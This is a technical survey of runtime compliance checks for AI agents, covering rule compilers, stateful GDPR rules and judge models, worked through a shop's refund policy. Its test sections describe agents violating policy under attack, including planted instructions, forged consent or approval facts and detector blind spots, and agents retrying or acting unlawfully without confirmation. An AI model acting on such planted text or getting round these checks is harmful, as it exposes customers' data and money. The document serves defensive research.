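The table compares this method with plain retrieval on three tasks. The scores are Matthews correlation coefficients, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

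| Task | Plain retrieval with GPT-5 | GraphCompliance |
|---|---|---|
| Does this UK law implement this EU directive? | 0.744 | 0.802 |
| Does this sentence in a privacy policy give information that the GDPR requires? | 0.612 | 0.682 |
| Does this contract clause conflict with the rest of the contract? | 0.698 | 0.793 |

The links may not account for all of the improvement, because the classifier was trained on labelled examples of each task, while GPT-5's prompt included only one. Retrieving more text did not always improve the score. On the contracts, it rose from 0.743 with one candidate provision to 0.793 with three, then fell to 0.723 with twenty. All three tasks compare legal documents with one another, so they show little about how well the method would work on tool calls.

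*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) retrieves rules by action instead. Before the agent starts work, the software extracts rules from laws and company policies and groups them by the action they restrict. When the agent tries to delete data, the software checks only the rules attached to deletion. In tests with attacks on web-browsing agents, it found 90.1% of the violated rules, with a false positive rate of 4.8%. This method does not depend on a similarity search when the agent makes a call, but if the software has attached a rule to the wrong action, it will not check that rule when the agent takes the action the rule restricts.

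A model that finds the right provision may still not follow it. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gave agents ordinary requests that they could carry out either lawfully or unlawfully, and compared the arguments of their tool calls with an answer key based on EU law. The best of seven models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, acted lawfully in 55.3% of runs. Putting the relevant articles in its instructions and telling it to comply made a negligible difference, though newer models may do better.

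### Rules that read the trace

Stateful rules suit legal duties that depend on the order of events. For example, consent must come before a marketing email, and an erasure request restricts what may follow it. *LEANGUARD* (2026) lists other facts that can determine whether a call is permissible, such as the state of the company's database, what the user has seen and whether the agent has already attempted the same operation.

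*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) sets out a general form for such a stateful rule. The rule takes the agent's identity, its path so far, its proposed next action and a record of relevant facts shared between agents. It returns the probability that the action would violate the policy, which for a fixed rule is either 0 or 1. The shared record is useful when, for example, one of the shop's agents has read a customer's complaint about an injury and another is choosing who receives a promotion. As in Cedar, the same inputs must give the same output, so that an auditor can reproduce a verdict.

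Regulators' guidance can also be expressed as a test on the trace. Nannini and colleagues report that the Spanish data protection authority's February 2026 guidance on agents includes a "rule of 2", under which an agent without human oversight should not combine untrusted input, access to sensitive data and autonomous action that affects people. A stateful rule could record when untrusted text enters the session and when the agent opens sensitive data, then escalate any action that affects someone once both have happened. Every customer message is untrusted input for the shop, so after the agent opens one sensitive record, all later refunds in that session would go to a manager.

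### How C-Trace labels a session

*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) turns four GDPR duties into stateful rules. The paper's software, C-Trace, intercepts each step of the agent loop and records it as an event. An event can be a user message, agent message, tool call, tool result, consent or erasure.

C-Trace then labels the event with data categories and purposes. The data categories are the kinds of personal data the event contains, such as an email address or a date of birth. C-Trace finds these by searching messages and tool arguments with regular expressions. The purposes are the reasons the agent is using the data. They come mainly from a table in which the company assigns each tool a purpose, and C-Trace adds any others it finds in the user's request.

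One of the test agents works for an online shop much like the one in this report. Its policy file declares support, sales and marketing as purposes. It lists the email address and order number as necessary for support and sales, but only the email address for marketing. The lookup and refund tools serve support, and the marketing email tool serves marketing.

After labelling an event, C-Trace tests it against the four rules and then forwards, blocks or redacts it. To redact an event, C-Trace removes data that the purpose does not require and tests the event again. It omits blocked events from the trace that the agent and later tests use. A separate audit trace keeps every event with its verdict. The GDPR applies to that trace too, because it contains personal data.

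### The four rules

The formulas below slightly simplify the paper's notation. The events, in order, are e_1, e_2 and so on. C(e) is the set of data categories in an event and P(e) is the set of its purposes. The symbol ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is", ∈ means "belongs to" and ⇒ means "requires that". A dot stands for any value.

**Consent**

```
∀i, ∀c ∈ C(e_i), ∀p ∈ P(e_i):
  processes(e_i, c) and p not in LegInt
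    ⇒  ∃j < i such that e_j = Consent(·, p, true)
```

If an event uses personal data for a purpose, the trace must already contain consent for that purpose, unless the company has listed the purpose as a legitimate interest (LegInt). The shop in the test lists "support" as a legitimate interest. Consent and legitimate interest are two of the GDPR's six legal grounds for using personal data. The others include a contract with the person and a legal obligation, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains. A company that relies on one of those would need to add an exception to the rule.

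Read literally, the formula accepts consent that the customer has since withdrawn, although the GDPR gives people the right to withdraw it. It also doesn't tie the consent to the person whose data the agent is using, so if one session handles a whole mailing list, it could accept one customer's consent for the use of another's data. A stricter version would require the latest consent record for that person and purpose to show that consent was given.

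**Purpose limitation**

```
∀i, ∀p ∈ P(e_i):  p ∈ Declared
```

The agent may use data only for purposes that the company has declared in its policy file. A call that serves several purposes breaks the rule if any of them is undeclared.

**Data minimisation**

```
∀i:  e_i = ToolCall(·)
  ⇒  every c ∈ C(e_i) is in necessary(p) for some p ∈ P(e_i)
```

A tool call may contain only data that is necessary for at least one of its purposes. C-Trace uses the company's list to determine what is necessary, so it can detect when the agent departs from the list but not when the list allows too much data. The rule also covers only the data sent to a tool. A lookup by email address and order number passes even if the tool returns the customer's date of birth, so the shop would need a separate test on tool results.

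**Erasure**

```
∀i, ∀j:  e_i = Erasure(·, s) and j > i  ⇒  not discloses(e_j, s)
```

Once a person has asked for erasure, no event in the trace may disclose their identifier, such as their email address. The GDPR has exceptions, for example for records a company is legally required to keep, and the company can add these to the test for particular purposes.

Under all four rules, no later event can undo a violation. C-Trace can therefore check each event for violations as it arrives, without waiting for the session to end.

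### One conversation under the rules

Kahani and colleagues illustrate each rule with a different ending to a shopping conversation. The table combines their four endings into one conversation with the kettle customer, whose refund a manager has already approved.

| Event | Data categories | Purpose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The customer reports a broken kettle | Email, order number | None | Forward |
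| 2. The agent looks up the order | Email, order number | Support | Forward |
| 3. The agent issues the refund | Order number | Support | Forward |
| 4. The customer claims to have consented to marketing yesterday and asks to sign up | Email | None | Forward |
| 5. The agent calls the marketing email tool | Email | Marketing | Block: no consent for marketing in the trace |
| 6. At the customer's request, the agent tries to export contact details to an analytics service | Email, address | Analytics | Block: undeclared purpose |
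| 7. The agent adds a date of birth and a government ID number to a lookup | Email, date of birth, ID number | Support | Block, or redact the two extra items |
| 8. The customer asks the shop to erase their data | Email | None | Record an erasure |
| 9. The agent's reply repeats the customer's email address | Email | Support | Block: disclosure after erasure |

C-Trace accepts a consent event only from the company's system for collecting consent, such as an opt-in form or a consent database, so the message in event 4 does not count as consent. Otherwise a customer, or an attacker posing as one, could create permission by typing a sentence. The customer may be telling the truth, though. If the database holds yesterday's consent, the shop's software has to load it into today's trace, or C-Trace will block a lawful email.

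C-Trace does accept a clear erasure request from the conversation. Treating erasure differently from consent makes sense because a false erasure event makes the rules stricter, while a false consent event would make them more permissive. The shop would still want to confirm who is asking before it deletes the data.

### Test results

Kahani and colleagues tested C-Trace with agents for a shop, an airline, a clinic and a bank opening accounts for new customers. They wrote attacks on each of the four rules, using two sets of prompts. For one set, a language model reworded requests, for instance to add urgency or a claim of authority. Attacks in the other set opened with published attack prompts. Each agent faced 400 attacks, with 50 conversations for each combination of rule and prompt set. Each also handled 100 harmless conversations, half of which looked suspicious because, for example, the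 user volunteered sensitive details.

All four agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The researchers set it up not to refuse requests, so that any protection would come from the checks. They compared C-Trace with two filters that examine one event at a time. One used regular expressions to block any tool call containing payment details, a date of birth, a government ID or health data. The other used Microsoft's Presidio to block messages and tool calls containing highly sensitive items such as card numbers.

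The first four numeric columns show the share of attack conversations in which a violation got through, averaged over the two prompt sets. The last column shows the share of harmless conversations with a false block.

| Agent and check | Consent | Purpose | Minimisation | Erasure | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, no check | 100% | 59% | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| Shop, regex | 100% | 58% | 0% | 47% | 0% |
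| Shop, Presidio | 98% | 49% | 15% | 50% | 2% |
| Shop, C-Trace | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Bank, no check | 100% | 58% | 42% | 48% | 0% |
| Bank, regex | 100% | 23% | 0% | 48% | 98–100% |
| Bank, Presidio | 100% | 57% | 0% | 48% | 0% |
| Bank, C-Trace | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The filters stopped few consent violations because a marketing email looks the same whether or not the customer agreed to it. They did much better on minimisation, where the evidence, such as an unneeded date of birth, is in the call. But the regex filter blocked 98% of the bank's ordinary harmless conversations and all of the harmless ones that looked suspicious. A bank has to collect dates of birth and ID numbers to verify new customers, so a check needs to consider the purpose as well as the data.

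The researchers also switched off one rule at a time. Without the consent rule, every consent attack on the shop and the bank succeeded again. Switching off the purpose rule let through at most 19% of the purpose attacks, because data used for an undeclared purpose usually lacks consent too.

Testing an event against the rules took a median of 1.8 microseconds on a laptop, about a thousandth of the time AgentTrust's rules took. This time covers only the formulas, and a full personal data detector such as Presidio would add more.

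### Why C-Trace let nothing through

The zeros in the table follow largely from the test's design. To score a consent attack, a separate program searched the accepted trace for a marketing call with no earlier consent, but C-Trace removes exactly those calls from the accepted trace. If both programs have correct labels and C-Trace has no bugs, the scoring program cannot find anything. Kahani and colleagues acknowledge that the test checks the logic of the rules and does not guarantee performance in real use.

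A similar check compared C-Trace with versions of the rules written in Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent, and in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. Rego keeps no history of its own, but it can apply stateful rules if the caller sends it the whole trace. The Rego version agreed with C-Trace on all 720 traces compared, and the temporal logic version agreed on all 400 of its traces. This is good evidence that the three programs implement the same rules, but it is not evidence that the rules match the GDPR.

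The test recorded no false blocks, but none of the harmless conversations contained an erasure request, so it could not show how often the erasure rule blocks legitimate actions. For example, a customer might ask for erasure while a refund is pending, and the shop may then need to send a confirmation to the same email address.

### What happens when labels are wrong

The researchers next removed data category labels at random, while the scoring program kept the correct ones. In a separate run, they added wrong labels to harmless conversations. The table gives the worst result among the four agents. Its miss rates count only attacks in which the agent committed a violation.

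| Share of labels affected | Consent misses | Purpose misses | Minimisation misses | Erasure misses | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 10% | 0% | 3% | 12% | 16% |
| 25% | 28% | 0% | 24% | 33% | 24% |
| 50% | 53% | 0% | 45% | 60% | 54% |

A missing label can stop C-Trace from applying a rule. The consent rule, for example, covers only events that contain personal data, so if the detector misses the email address in a marketing call, C-Trace forwards the call without applying the rule. Extra labels can cause false blocks by making an acceptable call appear to contain data it doesn't need. The bank had no false blocks at any noise level, probably because its main purpose allows most of the categories.

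Kahani and colleagues call a 10% loss of labels realistic, but they chose that rate rather than measuring it on a working detector. Random errors are also less harmful than real ones, which can be systematic. A detector that cannot recognise dates of birth in Portuguese will miss them every time, and an attacker who discovers this can exploit it repeatedly. The researchers recommend a detector that misses very little, tested on the company's own conversations, and suggest blocking uncertain cases that involve high-risk data.

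The shop could also label much of its data without the detector. A field called "recipient_email" always holds an email address, so the policy file can assign the label in advance. The marketing rule could require consent for every call to the marketing tool, whatever the detector finds. The shop would then need the detector mainly for free text, such as the agent's replies.

The researchers never corrupted the purpose labels, so the zeros in the purpose column are not evidence of reliability. In practice, these labels can be wrong too. The test shop's policy assigns its customer notification tool to support, which is exempt from the consent rule. Suppose the agent uses that tool to tell a customer that a refund is on its way and adds an offer of 20% off a new kettle. If the customer's request didn't mention marketing, C-Trace would label the message as support and allow it.

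### Where the law leaves room for disagreement

People could also disagree about whether that message needs consent. Kahani and colleagues found a similar problem when they compared their scoring program with GPT-4o-mini. They gave the model the text of the GDPR articles, but not their own formulas, and asked it to judge 251 conversations in which the program had found a violation. The model agreed with the program on 100% of the erasure cases, 99% of the minimisation cases and 91% of the purpose cases, but only 71% of the consent cases. It also reported violations in 4% of harmless conversations.

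The researchers attribute the lower figure for consent to uncertainty about when a company needs consent to use a support channel for another purpose. This is plausible because erasure and minimisation leave less to interpret once the events and the list of necessary data are fixed. But a small model may also have misread the articles, and nobody asked a lawyer to settle the cases, so the 71% does not mean that the consent rule is wrong 29% of the time. It does suggest that a check can follow its rule perfectly and still reach a result that another reader of the same law would reject.

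Kahani and colleagues describe their formulas as one reasonable reading of the GDPR and let companies replace them. The shop should therefore have a lawyer decide whether a discount in a refund notice counts as marketing, and write the answer into the policy file. C-Trace can then apply that decision consistently, and the shop can change it if a court or regulator disagrees.

### Duties that a test on actions cannot cover

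Some duties concern how a company is organised, so no tool call can meet or break them. Kahani and colleagues name three that C-Trace leaves out. A data protection impact assessment is a study of the risks to people, required before a company starts high-risk processing. If the shop never did one, each of its agent's calls could still pass all four rules. Breach notification requires a company to report certain leaks of personal data to the authorities, generally within 72 hours of learning about them. This duty applies even if no agent was involved, such as when a laptop is stolen. Records of processing describe what kinds of data a company uses and why. An audit trace can help a company compile these records, but a list of tool calls is not itself such a record.

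Software can test parts of some other duties.

| Duty | What a test on the trace can check | What remains for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system | Whether the agent's first reply includes a notice | Whether people notice and understand it |
| Keep data no longer than necessary | Whether the agent opens a record past its deletion date | Setting the date, and deleting records that no agent opens |
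| Limit fully automated decisions with serious effects on people | Whether a person approved the decision before it took effect | Whether that person really examined the case |
| Obtain valid consent | Whether a consent record exists | Whether the form explained the use clearly and left a free choice |

The company also has to establish its own legal role. If a software vendor runs the agent for the shop, the two need to determine who is the controller, who decides why and how to use the data, and who only processes it on the controller's instructions. Nannini and colleagues treat this as a legal analysis rather than a technical one. They also report the Spanish authority's view that the controller remains responsible even when an agent acts autonomously, so the shop would answer for an unlawful email even if no employee had chosen to send it.

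## Translating policy documents into executable rules

Kahani and colleagues wrote C-Trace's four rules by hand. A company handbook may contain hundreds of sentences about refunds, cancellations and approvals, and someone would have to translate them again whenever the handbook changed. Several research groups have therefore built compilers, programs that use a language model to turn a policy document into rules in advance. In most of these designs, ordinary code then applies the rules to each tool call.

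### From a sentence to a rule

Suppose the shop's handbook says, "Support staff may refund up to $75. A manager must approve anything larger." Suppose also that the agent now has a fourth tool, request_approval, which asks a manager to approve a refund and returns the answer. A typical compiler would handle the handbook passage in five steps.

1. It splits the document into clauses that each make one demand. These two sentences together make one: a refund above $75 needs a manager's approval.
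2. It ties the clause to a tool and its arguments, here issue_refund and the amount. The refund call contains nothing about approval, so that fact has to come from the result of an earlier request_approval call.
3. It generates a rule: block issue_refund when the amount exceeds 75, unless the trace contains a manager's approval for the same order and amount.
4. It verifies the rule. The tool and the amount field must exist, and the rule must leave request_approval free to run. Sample calls should show that $75.00 passes, $75.01 doesn't, and $89 passes once a manager has agreed.
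5. It loads the rule at the decision point. When the agent proposes the $89 kettle refund, a comparison and a search of the trace produce a block, without a model. The agent receives the clause as the reason and can ask for approval.

The handbook doesn't specify whether "anything larger" refers to one payment, all payments on an order, or everything a customer receives in a month, so the compiler has to decide. If the rule checks each payment separately, two refunds of $44.50 pass. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) calls one form of this problem a "cumulative sum violation", in which every step passes its check but the workflow breaks the policy. A stateful rule would prevent it, but someone has to notice during translation that the sentence needs one.

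### How NOMOS generates and checks rules

A model can interpret a policy sentence correctly and still write an unusable rule. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) give an example in *NOMOS* from a retail policy that tells the agent to authenticate each customer first. Their model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two lookup tools that perform the authentication, so no conversation could proceed past that step.

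Their compiler, also called NOMOS, restricts what the model can write. People first prepare a vocabulary of conditions, such as "the user has confirmed". For each condition they supply a small program that tests it, a list of the tools that can satisfy it, and a list of the arguments it reads. The compiler then makes four passes:

1. Ordinary code splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model matches each clause to a condition and to the tools it governs. The model may only complete the phrase "block when", because in earlier, freer versions it sometimes reversed a rule and blocked the permitted case. It does this five times, and a rule needs a majority to survive.
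3. Ordinary code compares each candidate rule with the list of tools and their arguments, then repairs or rejects the defective ones.
4. Ordinary code writes out the remaining rules, each with the sentence it came from, and a report of every repair and rejection.

A finished rule either forbids a call while a condition holds or blocks it until a condition holds. If a fact needed to check the condition is missing, the first type lets the call through and the second stops it. NOMOS prefers the second type for approvals and confirmations. Written this way, the shop's rule would block issue_refund until the refund is within the limit or a manager has approved it, so a refund over the limit would be stopped if the approval record failed to load.

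Yu and colleagues compiled an airline policy and a retail policy into candidate rules. The table shows how many of these rules had each defect and gives an invented example of each defect for the shop.

| Defect | Equivalent in the shop | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tool that would satisfy it | The agent can't call request_approval until a manager approves | 0 | 4 |
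| The rule demands confirmation for a lookup | The customer must confirm before the agent opens the order | 5 | 0 |
| The condition reads an argument the tool lacks | The refund limit applies to the email tool, which has no amount | 8 | 1 |
| No available tool can satisfy the condition | Large refunds need approval, but the agent has no way to request it | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers all tools and the compiler can't narrow it | A rule about refunds applies to every action | 11 | 2 |
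| Total | | 29 of 79 | 7 of 53 |

The compiler repaired some of these candidates, rejected others, and dropped four that lacked a majority. This left 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules. Most of the reduction came from merging duplicates, since the model had read each policy five times.

The checks need no second model or theorem prover. When Yu and colleagues switched them all off in a separate experiment, 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not work. A larger commercial model made two of the same kinds of error. But the checks mostly examine rules one at a time, so they can still miss two rules that each block the tool the other needs.

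### Which facts the rules may use

The refund rule depends on whether a manager has approved the refund. NOMOS takes facts only from fields in real tool results and from the user's own messages, and ignores anything the agent writes. If a planted instruction causes the agent to say that a manager has approved the refund, NOMOS doesn't count that statement as approval.

In NOMOS, a user's confirmation also covers only one attempt. In one test, a customer confirmed a booking, the booking tool failed because of a data-format error, and the agent tried again without asking. NOMOS blocked the second attempt. Yu and colleagues argue that an agent retrying on its own can drift from what the user agreed to.

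For some facts, one of the two permitted sources is more reliable than the other. A customer's message can show what the customer wants but not what a manager decided, so the shop's rule should accept approvals only from request_approval. Tool results can also contain false information. Yu and colleagues warn that an attacker could create a false fact by getting a value into a structured field that the rules read, for instance by sending someone a small payment to appear in their transaction history. The text "manager has approved refunds up to $500" in the delivery note does not affect the rule as long as no condition reads that field.

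### What the NOMOS rules changed

Yu and colleagues tested the rules on τ²-bench, a public benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers under a written policy. The agent ran on Gemma 4 26B, a fairly small open model. To avoid scoring the compiled rules against themselves, the researchers counted violations with separate rules they had written by hand.

| | Airline, no rules | Airline, NOMOS | Retail, no rules | NOMOS, retail |
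|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-changing calls that ran | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Share of those calls that broke the policy | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Average task success | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |

Each decision took about 3 microseconds. The airline agent changed far fewer records with the rules on, partly because NOMOS blocked 226 attempts. The increase in its average success rate could be due to chance, but the share of tasks it solved all three times rose from 23% to 37%, which is probably a real improvement. The small drop in success on retail tasks could also be due to chance.

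Of the 40 retail violations that remained, 21 broke two clauses for which the compiler had produced no rule. The compiler had found candidate rules in only 8 of the retail policy's 12 sections and 6 of the airline policy's 8. A missing rule causes no error message, so a company would need to compare the rules with the policy document to find the gaps.

The researchers also used AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants malicious instructions in text the agent reads. They wrote short security policies for it that mostly limited actions to recipients and targets the user had named. In the banking tasks, the share of successful attacks fell from 46.5% to zero, although in 8 of 288 runs the agent sent a payment requested by the attacker to someone already in the account's history, which the policy allowed. Success on ordinary banking tasks fell from 79% to 71%. In workplace messaging, it fell from 90%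 to 14%, because ordinary tasks there often involve a channel or link that the agent finds by reading.

### What other compilers verify

NOMOS's checks show that a rule can work, but not that it means the same as the sentence it came from. *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz et al., 2025) uses tests to check meaning. Its compiler, ToolGuard, has a model invent examples that comply with each clause and examples that violate it. ToolGuard turns these into tests and rewrites the rule's code until it passes or ToolGuard runs out of attempts. For the refund clause, the code should allow an $89 refund with approval and block one without it. But the examples come from the model's reading of the clause, so a misreading can appear in both the code and the tests.

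On 61 tests that the researchers wrote, the best code passed 82% on average when people had matched the clauses to tools, and 75% when a model had. When matching clauses to tools, GPT-4o found 77% of the relevant passages. Its combined score for finding relevant passages and avoiding irrelevant ones fell from 0.80 to 0.65 when the researchers appended another company's retail policies to the document. ToolGuard therefore lets an expert review both the matching and the code, and highlights parts of the document that no tool covers. Langflow's *Policies (Beta)* documents a component that lets developers use ToolGuard in agents they build with Langflow.

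Mathematical proof can cover more cases than tests. *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) uses a program verifier to prove that a rule's code meets stated conditions for every possible input. For the shop, a condition might be that the code returns "deny" whenever the amount exceeds 75 and "approved" is false. The proof does not show that the language model wrote the right conditions, or that the model reading the agent's data at run time fills in the amount and the value of "approved" correctly. If that model wrongly sets "approved" to "true", the proven code allows the refund.

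Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, describe FORGE, which they first circulated as PCAS. It uses Datalog, a logic language from database research, in which the refund rule could read:

```
Deny(a) :- IssueRefund(a), AmountOver75(a), not ManagerApproved(a).
```

FORGE denies action a if all three conditions on the right hold. A reference monitor, an enforcement point that every relevant action must pass through, holds each call until the Datalog engine returns a decision. FORGE also keeps a graph of which earlier events could have influenced each action. The shop could therefore require an approval that led to this refund, rather than accept any approval in the day's log. In a test with several agents querying a medical database, 40 unauthorised accesses occurred in 15 runs without a rule of this kind, and none occurred with it.

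Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that a denied action never runs, provided that FORGE intercepts every relevant action and receives correct facts. They do not guarantee that a model translates the policy into Datalog correctly. FORGE tests whether each requirement has a rule (coverage) and whether each rule has a basis in the text (faithfulness), but whoever deploys the policy must still make sure it is right. On τ²-bench, with three leading models from late 2025 and early 2026, FORGE raised average success from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. The median decision took under a millisecond.

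ShieldAgent, Chen and colleagues' system that groups rules by action, allows for errors in its rules. A model makes vague rules more specific, and experts may correct the result. The software then learns a weight for each rule, because treating every rule as absolute could block many permitted actions. Learned weights make sense for doubtful rules but suit the $75 refund limit badly, since a manager expects that limit to be absolute.

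| Compiler | What it verifies | What it leaves to people | Does checking a call need a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOMOS | The rule can work with the available tools | Preparing the vocabulary, and confirming that the rule matches the sentence | No |
| ToolGuard | The code passes tests that a model wrote | Reviewing the matching and the code | No |
| VeriGuard | The code meets conditions that a model wrote | Resolving ambiguities and confirming the conditions | Yes, to fill in the code's inputs |
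| FORGE | Every requirement has a rule and every rule has a basis in the text | Confirming that the policy is correct | Only if the author adds a classifier |
| ShieldAgent | Rules are specific and not redundant, in a model's judgement | Optional corrections | Yes, to decide which conditions hold |

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a commercial AWS service, drafts Cedar rules from plain English descriptions. Yu and colleagues describe a research system by Mondl and colleagues that also produces Cedar. One program generates the rules, and another uses Cedar's mathematical analysis to find rules that have no effect or conflict with one another. This analysis can miss a rule that is consistent but differs from the sentence it came from, as with AWS's refund rule for John.

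### Four hand-written rules

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tests four rule checks, called gates, written without a compiler for the airline tasks in τ²-bench. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the gates raised task success from 29.6% to 42.0%. A repeat with three times as many runs gave almost the same gain.

Blocking calls helped the agent finish tasks because the airline's tools carry out any well-formed request. If the agent cancels a ticket against policy, the tool reports success and the database is wrong. In 78% of the failed runs, the database was wrong but no tool had reported an error. A gate refuses the call and gives a reason, so the agent can try something else. The gates blocked 132 calls in 83 of 250 runs. On the 26 tasks where they blocked anything, success rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24, it rose by 5 points, which could be chance.

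Some of the gain may come from the explanation in the refusal rather than the block itself, and the study did not separate the two. A block also does not ensure that the agent recovers. On one task, the agent kept running into the same refusal and failed all five times. A newer model, GPT-5.2, also improved, from 61.2% to 71.6%, though that test was not repeated.

The gates did not help on eight retail tasks, where the tools already refuse many forbidden requests. The shop could likewise have its refund tool reject unapproved refunds over $75, so that the limit would apply however the agent reached the tool.

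Reddy and colleagues also compared each blocked call with a correct solution to the task, pooling results from several experiments.

| Gate | Blocks | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|
| The booking must be eligible for cancellation | 161 | 161 |
| The agent must read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 |
| Baggage changes must follow the allowance and the price rules | 42 | 2 |
| The number of passengers must not change | 9 | 9 |

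The cancellation gate accounted for most of the improvement. The baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42, even though people wrote it and its code is as deterministic as the cancellation gate's.

### Consistent rules can be consistently wrong

A fixed rule applies the same way every time, so correcting an error once fixes every later case. Until someone corrects it, the error affects every matching call, and a customer whom the rule wrongly refuses will get the same result if they try again.

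Yu and colleagues found that the compiler had mistranslated a sentence in a telecom policy, "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request". The resulting rule forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. The rule passed every static check because the condition and the tool both existed.

They caught it by replaying the rule over recorded conversations from an agent without rules. In conversations that had ended successfully, the rule would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. Replay takes little effort and needs no invented tests, but it finds only rules that refuse too much. Suppose the shop's refund tool takes amounts in dollars, but the compiler assumes cents and writes a $75 limit as 7500. The agent could then refund up to $7,500 without approval. The replay would show no wrongful refusals, and customers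 would have no reason to complain. A test with an unapproved $89 refund would expose the error.

Comparing two sets of rules can also fail to reveal a mistake that both contain. The airline policy bars customers from modifying basic economy flights but lets them move to a better cabin on the same flights. NOMOS's compiled rule blocked both kinds of change, and so did the researchers' hand-written rule. On the same conversations, the hand-written rules matched all 228 of the compiled rules' refusals. The researchers found the error only after another model reviewed a sample of refusals against the full policy and they checked the disputed cases in the transcripts.

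*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) provides some evidence that a policy's content matters more than the kind of system that applies it. The researchers gave the same facts about tools and tasks to a set of logic rules, a conventional program and a language model. With the full policy, all three gave the right answer in all 20 test scenarios. Performance fell substantially when the researchers removed the parts about combinations of actions and about whether a tool behaves as it should. The test was small, but its results fit those from the airline gates. The paper's security analysis assumes that the software evaluates the policy correctly, but the policy itself could still be wrong. In a separate test of rules for admitting tools, evidence from source code exposed more risky behaviour but also led the rules to block more harmless tools.

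### Clauses that resist translation

Sometimes a policy has no single correct translation. The airline policy requires the agent to describe a change and get a "yes" before making it, but doesn't specify whether one "yes" is enough when the agent describes three changes together. Yu and colleagues required a new confirmation for each change. If one "yes" can cover several changes, the violation rate without NOMOS falls from 66.3% to 36.8%, although the agent's behaviour is the same.

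Vague words are harder to translate. Suppose the shop's handbook allows "a reasonable refund for late delivery". A compiler could replace "reasonable" with "up to $20". That might suit a kettle that arrives two days late, but it is more than the full price of a $12 mug. It may also be too little for a wedding present that arrives after the wedding. Using a percentage of the price would solve the problem for the mug but not for the present. A reasonable amount depends on circumstances the handbook doesn't list, so any formula changes the policy. The word "necessary" has the same problem, which C-Trace avoids by having the company list the data each purpose requires.

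Even a condition that sounds factual can be hard to test when it depends on what was said in a conversation. *PolicyGuide* (2026) criticises FORGE and ShieldAgent for reducing dialogue to fixed conditions or keywords. NOMOS has the same weakness. One of its conditions tests whether the user requested a change by looking for verbs such as "update" or "pay". NOMOS refused a legitimate request to "add an event" because "add" wasn't among those verbs.

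Compilers handle such clauses differently. ToolGuard sets aside any clause it can't check with the available information and records an explanation for an expert. VeriGuard prompts the policy's author to resolve ambiguities, but selects the most plausible reading if nobody is available. NOMOS rejects any rule whose condition is not in its vocabulary. With any of the three, the shop may need to review an unenforced clause or an interpretation that no manager chose.

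A system can also use fixed code for one part of a clause and a model for the rest. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a compiler that writes code for dates, amounts and other facts in tool records, and turns conditions that depend on the conversation into yes-or-no questions for a model. The software counts an answer as "no" only if the model gives "yes" a probability of 5% or less. During development, the compiler dropped questions on which the model confidently reported a violation in more than 10% of calls, including 17 of the 86 questions for the airline policy. This removes badly worded questions, but it could also remove a rule that the agent often breaks. The software also lets a call run unchecked once the agent has used its two chances to revise it.

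That last feature would be unacceptable for the refund limit but might be tolerable for small payments. The shop could let a model or an employee judge what is reasonable for a late delivery and still apply the fixed $75 rule to the total refunded on each order. A poor judgement would then cost the shop at most $75 per order, unless a manager had approved more.

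## Services in which a language model judges compliance with written rules

A judge model can apply the handbook's "reasonable refund for late delivery" without anyone replacing "reasonable" with a number. The checking software sends the model that rule, the agent's proposed refund and the conversation so far, with a prompt to decide whether the refund complies. The judge can treat a late kettle differently from a wedding present that arrives after the wedding, even though nobody wrote a rule for either. But because the judge is a language model, it can be wrong about cases that look easy.

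### What the judge receives and returns

Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, publish the full prompt for a judge that checks each call before it changes a record. The prompt contains the proposed call, the company's policy, a checklist for that tool, and the conversation with its tool results. Suppose the shop's handbook also requires the customer to agree to the amount of a late-delivery refund. In shortened form, the judge's input and output might look like this:

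```
Proposed call:  issue_refund(order: "K-2207", amount: 20)
Policy:         "A reasonable refund for late delivery ..."
History:        (the conversation and tool results)

Delivery was late, according to the order record:   MET
Amount is reasonable in the circumstances:          MET
Customer agreed to the amount:                      NOT MET

VERDICT: BLOCK
Message to the agent: Offer the customer $20 and wait for
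a clear yes before issuing the refund.
```

The judge writes everything below the first blank line, and ordinary code reads the verdict and holds or releases the call. The prompt tells the judge to mark every item before giving a verdict. A step counts as unmet if the history contains no sign of it, and facts must come from tool results rather than the user's claims. The message goes back to the agent, which can ask the customer and try again. A person reviewing the log can use the reasons too, but they come from the same model and don't prove how it reached the verdict.

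Kang and colleagues prove that a check limited to the call itself cannot do this job. Let A be the proposed call, H the history before it, and p(H, A) the probability that the call complies, given both. Suppose a check scores each call between 0 and 1, and its error is the average squared distance from the right answer (1 for compliant, 0 for not). Compared with the best check that has the history, leaving the history out adds at least this much error:

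```
E[ Var( p(H, A) | A ) ]
```

This is how much the probability of compliance varies between histories that lead to the same call, averaged over all calls. Suppose half of the shop's $20 refunds follow a customer's agreement and half don't. However much computation it uses, a check that reads only the call can do no better than score them all 0.5, for an error of 0.25, while a check that also reads the history could reduce the error to zero.

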